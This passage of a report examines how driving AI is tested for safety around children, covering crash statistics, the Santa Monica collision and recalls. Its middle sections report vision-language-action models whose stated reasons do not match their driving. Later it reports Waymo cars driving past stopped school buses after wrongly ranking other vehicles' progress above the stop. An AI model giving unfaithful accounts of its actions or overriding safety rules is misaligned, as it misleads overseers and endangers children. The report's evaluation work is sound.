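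ln(P/(1 − P)) = −1.95 + 3.02T + 1.33B − 0.87U − 0.05F − 4.18L

P is the probability of overtaking. T is the time to collision and F is the waiting time, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. B is 1 if there is a vehicle behind, U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and L is 1 if there is a limit on the explanation. Each of these three is otherwise 0.

| Condition | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
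| All variables at 0 | 12.4% |
| Longest time to collision | 74.3% |
| Vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Longest wait | 11.9% |
| Short explanation | 0.2% |

The model's response to the oncoming vehicle is encouraging, since a larger gap is a good reason to consider overtaking. Waiting time made no significant difference. A hurried passenger made the model more cautious, which surprised the researchers.

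The requested length of the explanation had the largest effect. Asking for a few sentences cut the odds of overtaking by a factor of about 66, while going from the shortest to the longest time to collision raised them by a factor of about 20. A limit on length isn't a reason to stay behind a cyclist, so this is a serious failure under the tracking condition.

There were signs of this problem in an earlier check. With unlimited explanations and separate branches, GPT-4.1 overtook in 77% of runs on an empty road but in 93% when a vehicle was approaching. With short explanations, the figures were 97% and 0%, which is much more sensible. Suryana and colleagues counted the 93% as agreement with experts, and so in favour of the branching prompt, although the experts had judged a scene with an empty opposite lane.

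These results don't show how a robotaxi would treat a child, because the models were general-purpose ones following a prompt, they judged still images, and no scene contained a child. The models also took about 4 s to give even a short answer, and a car at 30 km/h travels 33 m in that time. In a follow-up simulation, the car matched the cyclist's speed while it waited for an answer, which it couldn't do with a child who had just ridden out. A tester could still use the experimental design for the scooter scene by asking for an approach speed instead of a decision to overtake, and by varying the adult's hand and the child's movement instead of the traffic.

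### Braking for the wrong cue

Some policies learn by copying recorded human driving, which is called imitation learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes one way this can go wrong. Suppose the recordings show the dashboard as well as the road, and a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can then reproduce most of the recorded braking by braking whenever the light is on, without learning anything about pedestrians. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy has no signal to start braking.

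The researchers found this in simple control tasks and video games. Policies given their own previous action as input imitated the recordings better but performed worse when put in control. In the same year, Codevilla and colleagues reported a related fault in simulated driving. Their cars stopped and then failed to set off again, because a stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary.

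Near the crossing, a copied policy might brake because the car ahead is braking, or because there are railings outside the school. It would do well in tests that included those cues but badly when a child rode out on a street without them. A paired test can detect this by removing the child and keeping the railings, then removing the railings and keeping the child.

The closest evidence on current models that combine vision, language and driving comes from their answers to questions. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorted the objects visible in real street scenes into three groups. An "active" object affects how the car is moving now. A "dormant" one doesn't, but could within half a second by making a single move, as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A "distractor" fits neither description.

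The team put 7,285 questions about these scenes to 13 models, ten of them built for driving. The driving models were on average 6.8 percentage points more accurate about active objects than about distractors. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to treat conspicuous distractors as if they influenced the car. The three general-purpose models were 6.5 points more accurate about distractors. Part of the gap might come from a tendency to answer "yes". Even the best model scored only 70.6%, where guessing would have scored 45.8%.

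It also isn't clear that a model with this bias brakes for bystanders. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with how closely their predicted paths matched the recorded driving (r = −0.1).

The benchmark is also weak for judging a car near children because it counts an object as active only if it affected the recorded driver. If that driver passed a child at the kerb without slowing, the child counts as dormant at most, even though her parents may want her presence there to affect the car's speed. Most of the children in the Cologne recordings would have counted as dormant.

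### Are children harder to detect?

A car can't respond to a child it hasn't detected, and children may be harder to detect than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues ran eight research pedestrian detectors on street images. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

This is a large gap, but it comes from software that processed one camera image at a time. A robotaxi combines many images with lidar and radar, so it has several more chances to detect a child. The figure is a good reason to test commercial systems for the same bias, but it is a poor estimate of how large the bias would be in those systems.

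If a detector misses children more often than adults, the obvious explanation is that children are smaller. A tester can check this by comparing a child and an adult who look equally tall to the camera, such as a 1.2 m child at 20 m and a 1.8 m adult at 30 m. If the detector misses both equally often, the difference is mostly due to size, and better cameras may reduce it. If it still misses the child more often, the developer may need to add more examples of children to the training data.

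With newer driving models, testers can check which people the model mentions. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models in a simulator. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane 10 to 20 m ahead, ORION mentioned the pedestrian 25% of the time and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 did so 76% of the time. Within 10 m, ORION did so 100% of the time and Alpamayo 1.5 86%. These rates cover pedestrians in general, so they don't show whether either model overlooks children more often than other pedestrians. A model may also detect someone without mentioning them.

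### Cars that give reasons for their driving

Alpamayo and ORION are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and produce text and a path for the car to follow. Alpamayo writes one sentence linking a cause to a manoeuvre, such as slowing for a pedestrian at a crossing. A second component then generates the path from the images and the model's internal record of the sentence.

If such sentences were reliable, a tester could learn from them why the car slowed at the van. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the driving. Training a car to write explanations might improve its driving even if the explanation it gives at the van has little to do with its speed there.

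One cause is the design of some models. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model can produce the text and the path side by side from the same visual features, without the path explicitly depending on the text.

The best evidence that Alpamayo's sentences affect its driving comes from Nguyen and colleagues at Uber. They replaced the text Alpamayo 1.5 produced with text they chose and kept everything else the same. On an empty simulated road, a false statement about a pedestrian shortened the path predicted for the next two seconds by 0.35 m on average, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. When they inserted the false statement continuously, the car travelled 15 m less in 5.9 s than it did without it. Putting the model's own sentence back in didn't change the predicted path, so the replacement procedure wasn't causing the braking.

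ORION failed the same kind of test. One passage of its own text shortened its predicted path by 0.44 m, but the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 m, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. ORION's text had still matched its driving more often than Alpamayo's had, so a tester who only compared each model's text with its driving would have trusted the wrong model.

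Manalu and colleagues are more sceptical about Alpamayo. They edited its sentences on real footage and measured how far the path moved, after subtracting the movement caused by merely paraphrasing them. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 m on average and its end point by 2.1 m. The average shift was about a fifth of the shift from blanking all the cameras, and they call this a weak coupling. But blanking every camera is an extreme comparison, and two metres can decide whether a car stops short of a child. A more serious limitation is that they measured how far the path moved, not whether it moved as the new sentence required.

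They also compared the direction stated in each model's unedited text with the side on which its path ended. The text and path of AutoVLA, a model from another group, matched in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. Those of Alpamayo 1.5 matched in 71 of 155, no better than chance. The comparison may be a little unfair to Alpamayo because some of its statements concern small nudges within a lane, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 m apart, which suggests many of them were turns at junctions.

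The disagreement about Alpamayo 1.5 is probably due largely to differences in what the cameras showed. Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on empty roads in a simulator, which were unlike the footage NVIDIA had trained it on. They warn that its vision was probably weaker there, so the text had more influence than usual. Real footage gave the model more useful visual information. When Chembu and colleagues gave it contradictory explanations for a single real scene, its path didn't change at all.

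If this is right, the text could matter most when the child is behind the van and the cameras provide little information. That influence could be harmful if the text is wrong. On a simulated suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 described speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four trials. These false descriptions did explain why the car had stopped, since it finished every trial once the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate.

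There is better evidence that the sentences depend on what is in view. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named, the new text never described it as still there. But the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre described in the new text. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites the reverse problem in an earlier model, Alpamayo-R1, where small changes to the images altered the driving, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while the stated reasons stayed the same.

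Training may help make a model's words and actions agree. The false statements had three to five times as much effect on version 1.5, which NVIDIA had trained further for this purpose, as on Alpamayo-R1. Nguyen and colleagues credit that training, but they also say version 1.5 had more data and a stronger underlying model.

Ordinary training for better paths is less promising. Foutter and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, had an annotator compare 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models before and after such training. The path often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. When they instead rewarded a model for explanations that fitted the scene, the path and each other, it responded to altered scenes 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model.

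For now, a stated reason is mainly useful for suggesting what to test. If the car slows at the van and the car's explanation mentions a child, the tester can erase the child and keep the van. If the child was the reason, both the explanation and the speed should change. If only the explanation changes, the car was slowing for something else.

A mismatch between the text and the driving is more informative than a match. If the text mentions a child and the car speeds up, at least one of the two is wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking for such mismatches while the car is driving. This could catch some faults before they hurt anyone, but it would miss a car that overlooks the child, reports a clear road and drives past the van at 30 km/h, because its text and driving agree.

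## Evidence from driving logs and fleet records

A car that overlooks a child and drives past her at 30 km/h usually harms no one, because most children stay on the pavement. Robotaxi fleets now drive far enough to encounter children who step into the road. Waymo says that, at its scale, its cars regularly encounter pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars. But outsiders learn little about how the cars respond, because the public records consist mainly of crashes.

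### Waymo's count of injured pedestrians

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers on roads other than freeways. By the end of 2025, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles in four urban areas with nobody at the wheel. They had been in 5 crashes that injured a pedestrian, 92% fewer than the 66 Waymo estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo has since added Atlanta and extended the count to June 2026. The total is now 7 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers.

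Data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires from every operator of automated vehicles. Waymo bases the figure for human drivers on police records and mileage estimates from the same counties. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, then raises the result because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This last step slightly favours Waymo. Without it, the expected number of crashes to the end of 2025 would fall from 66 to about 45, and the reduction would still be 89%.

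With only five crashes, chance could also have affected the result. If we treat the human figure as exact, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 82% to 98%. Even an 82% reduction would be a large improvement for pedestrians.

The comparison is less informative about the school run. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. The count also includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so it would exclude a child who swerved away from one and fell off her scooter.

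### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads, didn't involve automated driving or lacked a usable description, which left 736.

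Many of these were tiny scrapes that a human driver would never have reported, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the same crash had involved an ordinary car. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos. They then compared those 64 with about 900,000 cases of human drivers in police-reported crashes, using Waymo's published mileage of about 50 million miles.

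| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall reduction of 68% is convincing, especially since the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The pedestrian result is much weaker. Human drivers would have had about four such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's single crash is compatible with a rate anywhere from 97% lower to 69% higher than theirs. This result neither contradicts nor independently confirms Waymo's own figure, which covers several times as many miles.

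The filter also removed most of the incidents in which a vehicle touched a pedestrian. There were 39 of these among the 736 incidents, which involved automated vehicles from all companies, some with a human supervisor, and the researchers judged 33 of the 39 too minor for a police report. Leaving these out was necessary for a fair comparison with human drivers, whose minor bumps rarely reach the records, but a parent would still want to know if a robotaxi had nudged a child.

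Neither comparison separates children from adults. Waymo has categories for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but none for scooter riders. Teoh and colleagues identified scooters and similar devices in the federal reports, but left them out because the police data didn't identify them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an earlier comparison of San Francisco crash rates, has a crash type for pedestrians but puts scooters and bicycles under "Multiple Vehicle Collision". A child on a kick scooter could therefore be counted in any of several categories. Waymo's whole record includes only seven pedestrian injuries, so a breakdown by age would leave too few crashes to compare anyway.

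Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* objects that the IIHS study counts only collisions and so leaves out dangerous conduct such as passing school buses. It also objects, in its title, that the human benchmark is too low. The human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a fleet can beat it without driving as a careful person would. Teoh and colleagues partly accept this second objection. Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its earlier analyses, and says its own crash comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

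### Hit from behind while yielding

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, looks at individual crashes instead of rates. It reviews Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo's driverless cars probably covered more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
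|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user crashed into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility mixed or unclear | 4 |

In six of the 48 crashes in which a Waymo was hit from behind, it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. The authors conclude that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. The main exception is the collision with a child in Santa Monica.

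In one of the unclear cases, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road, and the vehicle behind hit the Waymo. In another, a Waymo turning right in Palo Alto stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist entering it against a red light. The cyclist hit the side of the car and had minor injuries. The authors think the collision might not have happened if the car had kept moving.

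The article gives good reason to think that Waymo's cars seldom cause serious crashes by driving aggressively. It is weaker evidence that they err mostly on the side of caution, because a car that stops needlessly in a busy city nearly always has someone behind it who can hit it, while passing a van too fast leads to a crash report only if somebody comes out from behind the van at that moment.

The six crashes matter because the driver behind also has a stake in how the robotaxi brakes. Suppose it brakes for the child from 30 km/h at 7 m/s². If the driver behind is travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 s to respond and then also brakes at 7 m/s², she needs a gap of 12.5 m to avoid a collision. If the robotaxi slows at 2 m/s² instead and she responds in the same way, she needs just over 3 m. At 8 m behind, she would hit the robotaxi if it braked at 7 m/s² but not if it slowed at 2 m/s².

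Slowing gently before the van would therefore help both the child and the following driver. The article doesn't report how hard the six Waymos braked or how closely the other drivers were following, so we can't tell whether slowing earlier and more gently would have prevented any of the crashes.

Overall, Waymo's caution does not seem to have made driving behind its cars more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though the interval just includes no difference. Through the end of 2025, Waymo counted 57 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, when 102 were expected. These reductions are much smaller than the one for pedestrians, unsurprisingly, since a car can't make the driver behind it pay attention.

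Harm caused by yielding is also hard to find in such statistics. If a car stops for a child and another vehicle hits the car from behind, Teoh and colleagues count a front-to-rear crash, and the child doesn't appear in the pedestrian row.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared how often automated cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often the vehicle behind hit them. Among rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the ratio was 0.12 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 for human drivers. Jang points out that abrupt braking would distort this ratio by making other drivers hit the automated car more often.

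Jang found no sign of the distortion, since automated cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when someone hit them from behind. This check doesn't seem sufficient, because a car that brakes hard and unexpectedly may well be hit before it stops.

### Whether robotaxis stop at crosswalks

Crash records can't show how often a robotaxi drives on while someone is waiting to cross, so someone has to stand at the crossing and count. In late 2024 a Washington Post columnist filmed Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a crosswalk in San Francisco. Videos like these show that the cars sometimes fail to yield, but not how often this happens across a fleet or whether human drivers do better at the same crossing. The software has also changed since then.

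Morris, Craig and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle*, used a better study design to examine a slow automated shuttle in Rochester, Minnesota. Observers recorded traffic there for 27 days. They compared yielding by the shuttle and by ordinary vehicles at the same intersections, and compared ordinary vehicles on the shuttle's route with those elsewhere. The second comparison helps show whether the crossings on the route were unusual to begin with.

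The main danger came from drivers around the shuttle, who were more likely to overtake it, including in "multiple threat" situations, where one vehicle stops for a pedestrian and hides her from a driver passing it. The researchers blame the shuttle's very low speed, the queues behind it and its poor signals to other drivers.

A robotaxi is much faster than this shuttle, so the risk is probably smaller, but an impatient driver could still overtake one that approaches the crossing very slowly.

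A similar count for robotaxis would need a fixed definition of someone who wants to cross, such as a person standing at the kerb and facing the road. It should include every vehicle that passes, whether or not it stops, and record how early each one slows. Observers should also note children who are only riding past, so that the count also captures needless stops.

### The recorded child does not react

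A company can also use its recordings to test new software. In log replay, a simulator puts the new software in charge of the car while everyone else repeats what they did in the recording. This is inexpensive and draws on recordings of real streets and children, but it becomes unrealistic once the new software drives differently from the old, because the recorded people can't react to the change.

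Suppose a recorded car approached the crossing at 30 km/h. A child waited at the kerb, 3 m from its path, and rode out at 3 m/s one second after the front of the car had passed her. The new software drives the last 20 m at 18 km/h, so it reaches the crossing 1.6 s later than the recorded car. In the replay, the child still sets off at the recorded moment, when the new car is 3 m short of her path. Unless the car brakes, she rides into its side. A real child would probably have seen the car and kept waiting.

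The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the recorded car slowed to 18 km/h, the child may have ridden out in front of it because she saw it slowing. In the replay, a car whose new software keeps to 30 km/h passes her before she rides out, so the simulator reports no conflict, even though we don't know what she would have done in front of the faster car.

In both examples, log replay makes the faster car look safer. A developer who used it to choose between two versions of the software could therefore pick the wrong one, even with thousands of real recordings.

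Log replay is still useful for the first moments of a scene, before the new car's position differs much from the recorded one. A tester could check whether the new software detects the child as early as the old software did, and whether the car starts to slow before it reaches the van. After that, the results become less informative the longer the replay runs. The recorded camera images also stop matching the car's position, so the simulator has to generate new ones.

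### Simulated people who react

Reactive simulation replaces the recorded child with a model that responds to the car. The simulator starts from a real moment in the logs, with the van, the crossing and the child in their recorded positions. At each later step, the model determines whether the child waits, speeds up or turns back. Developers can fit such a model to many recordings of how people behaved near cars.

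The tester can then run the same moment hundreds of times at different approach speeds. If the simulated child rides out in 4% of runs when the car slows early and in 1% when it doesn't, early slowing may be encouraging her to cross. The tester could not discover this by replaying logs or using a dummy on a track.

The answer depends on how accurate the model is. Most pedestrians in city recordings are adults, so a model fitted to all of them may simulate a child who behaves like an adult and looks before crossing. It may also make everyone a little too sensible, because foolish moves, which matter most in the test, are rare in the recordings. The Michigan researchers had to add drivers' mistakes to their simulated traffic and adjust how often those mistakes occurred.

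A developer could test the model on children whose data weren't used to fit it, by comparing how often simulated and real children wait and how large a gap in traffic they accept. A stronger test is whether the simulator can predict how real children's behaviour will change after a software update makes the cars approach crossings more slowly. A model that only describes how children reacted to the old software could easily fail this test.

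### What a clean record proves

Companies may also point to a large number of encounters with children in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that the car fails in a proportion p of encounters and that each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of n encounters without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level:

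p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean encounters, the car could still be failing as often as 3 times in every 1,000. To support a claim of at most one failure in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 clean encounters.

The encounters also have to be ones in which the car could have failed. If the child stayed on the pavement in 990 of the 1,000, only the other ten tested whether the car could stop for her. Even if it stopped all ten times, the upper bound on the rate at which it fails to stop is 26%, and the other 990 encounters don't lower it.

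It is also generous to assume that the encounters are independent. A thousand passes along one quiet street are weak evidence about a busy one, because a weakness that matters on the busy street may never show up on the quiet one. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts after each software update. A fleet that meets 1,000 children a day needs 300 days to collect 300,000 encounters, and developers rarely leave their software unchanged for that long. Waymo's crash comparison pools all versions to get enough miles. Pooling is normal in road safety research, but it means that a good overall record could hide a recent decline in safety.

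### Speeds that happened to harm no one

Crash rates are particularly poor at revealing precautionary slowing. Suppose a child rides out dangerously close at one parked van in 100,000. A fleet that passes 200,000 vans at 30 km/h will meet two such children on average, with a 14% chance of meeting none. If it meets none, it will have the same crash record as a fleet that slowed at every van.

The approach speeds would distinguish the two fleets almost immediately. If speeds past similar vans typically vary by about 4 km/h either side of the average, measurements from 100 vans are enough to estimate that average to within 1 km/h. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) makes a similar point about minor collisions, which happen often enough to support statistical conclusions after fewer miles than serious ones need. Approach speeds require even less driving, because every van the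 car passes provides a measurement.

Fleet records could supply several measures of this kind, each with its own weakness.

| Measure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed past parked vans near schools | Whether the car slows as a precaution | Traffic jams slow cars too |
| Time between the child leaving the car's path and the car arriving | How close she came to being hit | Children who avoid the cars make the gaps look generous |
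| Hardest braking after someone steps out | Whether the car approached too fast or responded late | A car that never brakes has no hard braking |
| Distance to the vehicle behind when the car brakes | The risk to following drivers | Some people follow too closely whatever the car does |

Near misses also need a definition that the company can't adjust after seeing the results. If a near miss means an interval of less than 1 second, a fleet that always leaves 1.1 seconds will have none, though every pass may have frightened a child.

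### Who holds the records

Waymo's cars record their surroundings with many kinds of sensors, so the company should be able to calculate most of these measures. It lets anyone download its mileage by location and a list of its crashes. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. But the downloads don't include the speed at which its cars passed parked vans on trips without a crash.

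Even less is public about other companies. No national rule requires them to report mileage, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the crash descriptions in the federal data had some information blacked out, and some were blacked out entirely. Understanding AI reports that Tesla removes almost everything important from its descriptions.

The operators also write these descriptions, which affects how readers see the crash. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them. People may be less influenced by the descriptions than the model was, but both the IIHS study and the review of 78 crashes relied on people reading what operators had written.

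IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. These figures would allow fair comparisons between companies, but they would not show how the cars approach a crossing.

A regulator could fill that gap by requiring each operator to report the distribution of its cars' speeds past parked vehicles near schools, by hour and software version. Such a summary would contain no pictures of children and little that a competitor could copy. An independent auditor could check it against a random sample of the original recordings.

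Parents and researchers can measure approach speeds without waiting for such a rule. They can use a camera or a radar gun near a school to compare robotaxis with human drivers passing the same parked van, but only the company could tell them whether a car that slowed had detected the child.

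## Evidence from investigated incidents

Federal investigators can demand a car's internal records, which parents with a radar gun can't get. In December 2025, after Waymo's robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses, NHTSA sent the company *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency demanded a brief explanation of the car's decision in each case, and video from at least 30 seconds before each violation, synchronised with the car's speed, the path it was planning and the paths it predicted for other road users. This material would often let an investigator tell whether a car failed to detect a child or detected her and drove on. A company that fails to answer risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

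But investigators usually get involved only after something has gone wrong, and the public sees only part of what they collect.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate companies, published a preliminary report in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to the report, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h) on a dry road in clear daylight. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane.

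The girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the Waymo. She crossed quickly between that vehicle and the one ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that stood between her and the approaching car. The Waymo braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

She came from the car's left, so she had almost crossed in front of it when it hit her. A running child covers the last half metre in a fraction of a second, and a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her.

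NHTSA describes the scene differently. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened its file PE26001, says the child ran out from behind a "double parked SUV", with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's description of a queue is probably better, because the NTSB had video from the school and from the car, whereas NHTSA wrote its summary five days after the crash, partly from Waymo's own report. However, a driver who stops in a traffic lane to let a child out is arguably double-parked too.

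The difference matters when recreating the scene on a test track. A double-parked SUV outside a school is an obvious sign that someone may be getting out, while a queue at a stop sign looks like ordinary traffic. Waymo's car might approach the two scenes at different speeds, because uncertainty about parked vehicles sometimes slowed it in the company's track tests.

The accounts also differ on smaller points. Santa Monica police did not report any injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that witnesses called 911, while the NTSB says a Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan did. NHTSA is also investigating what Waymo did after the impact, so it will presumably want to establish who called 911.

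### Why Waymo and NHTSA can both be right

Waymo says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This figure presumably comes from NIEON, the company's reference driver.

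The NTSB confirms the 17 mph speed and the braking. It gives no impact speed but says the car came to rest almost immediately, which fits Waymo's account. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car travels about half a metre after a 6 mph impact and almost 3 m after a 14 mph impact.

The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so the two impacts differ by a factor of

(14/6)² ≈ 5.4

If Waymo's figures are right, the car's quick response spared the girl a much harder blow.

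Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed but published neither the calculation for this crash nor the assumptions behind it. We can still check whether 14 mph is plausible. If the human and the car both brake at 7 m/s², a human who starts braking only about 0.3 s after the car would hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6. Many attentive drivers would start braking even later, so the figure doesn't seem to exaggerate the car's advantage.

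NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in the seconds before the child appeared, given that it was close to a school at drop-off time with children around. The agency is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and near school zones, and whether they keep to the speed limits there.

The same figures show how much the approach speed mattered. A car that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance s slows from v₀ to v₁ according to

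v₀² − v₁² = 2as

Waymo's car went from 17 to 6 mph in the distance it had. With the same braking over the same distance, a car could have stopped completely from

√(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9 mph

If the car had been travelling about 1 mph slower, it would therefore have stopped before reaching her. This assumes that the car brakes steadily from the same point and that the girl takes the same path. It slightly overstates the reduction needed, because a slower car would also have travelled less far before its brakes acted. With a response time of 0.3 s and braking of 7 m/s², the highest speed from which the car could have stopped in time rises to about 16.2 mph. Waymo's figures are rounded, but if "about 17" means anything from 16.5 to 17.5 and "under 6" means 5.5 to 6, the reduction needed stays close to 1 mph.

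The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. On the same assumptions, a car that had continued at 15 mph would have stopped about 0.7 m short of the girl. A human who responded 0.3 s later than the car could have stopped in time from about 13 mph. So Waymo's car may well have done better than an attentive human driving at 17 mph, but worse than a more cautious human driving slower.

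After a crash, it is easy to work out what speed would have been safe. If the girl had run out half a metre closer to the car, 15.9 mph would also have been too fast, and someone could have made the same argument for a lower speed. The arithmetic shows that speed mattered, but not what speed the car should have chosen. That depends on what people could reasonably expect outside a school at 8:30, and it seems obvious that they should expect children to cross between cars.

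The speed also doesn't show whether the car was driving cautiously. It was going 8 mph below the limit, perhaps because the software had allowed for the school and the children. But the car had also just turned a corner and may still have been accelerating. A car that accelerates from a stop at 1.5 m/s² needs about 19 m to reach 17 mph. Waymo could settle this by showing the software's target speed and what it would have been with no school or children nearby.

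NHTSA asked Waymo how it identifies school zones and determines their speed limits. The answer appears to be blank in the public copy of Waymo's response, presumably because the company considers it confidential. For now, outsiders have Waymo's account of how well the car reacted, but little evidence about whether it had been cautious enough.

### Cars that stopped for school buses and drove on

There is much less room for disagreement about how a car should behave near a stopped school bus. When an American school bus stops to load or unload children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. Every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

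On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a school bus that was letting children off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then turned across the front of the bus, near the children, and drove away past the stop arm on the bus's other side. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, in October. Since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

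Atlanta's schools counted six incidents of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 in the first months of its school year. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) reports that in one of the Austin incidents, a Waymo set off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

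Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

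The car had therefore detected the bus and stopped for it. It left because it made a wrong prediction and gave too much priority to keeping out of the way. A speed trace would have shown only that the car stopped for a few seconds and moved off, which could also have happened if it had stopped detecting the stop arm.

The feature for keeping out of the way predated the August release but had not caused this behaviour before. The earlier version could have passed a test of how the car treats school buses, but that result would no longer have been valid after engineers changed a different part of the software.

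Waymo's repair stops the car from prioritizing other vehicles' progress over staying stopped for a school bus. In a rulebook, this would amount to moving one rule above another. Testers should also check what happens when an ambulance comes up behind a Waymo waiting for a school bus, because the new ranking could keep the car in place when it should make room.

Waymo points out that none of these violations led to a collision, and that the sensors and software for detecting people kept working while its cars passed the buses. This reduces the danger, but in Santa Monica a car detected a child as soon as she appeared and still hit her. Children getting off a bus may also rely on its stop arm and not look for cars.

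### What the school districts asked for

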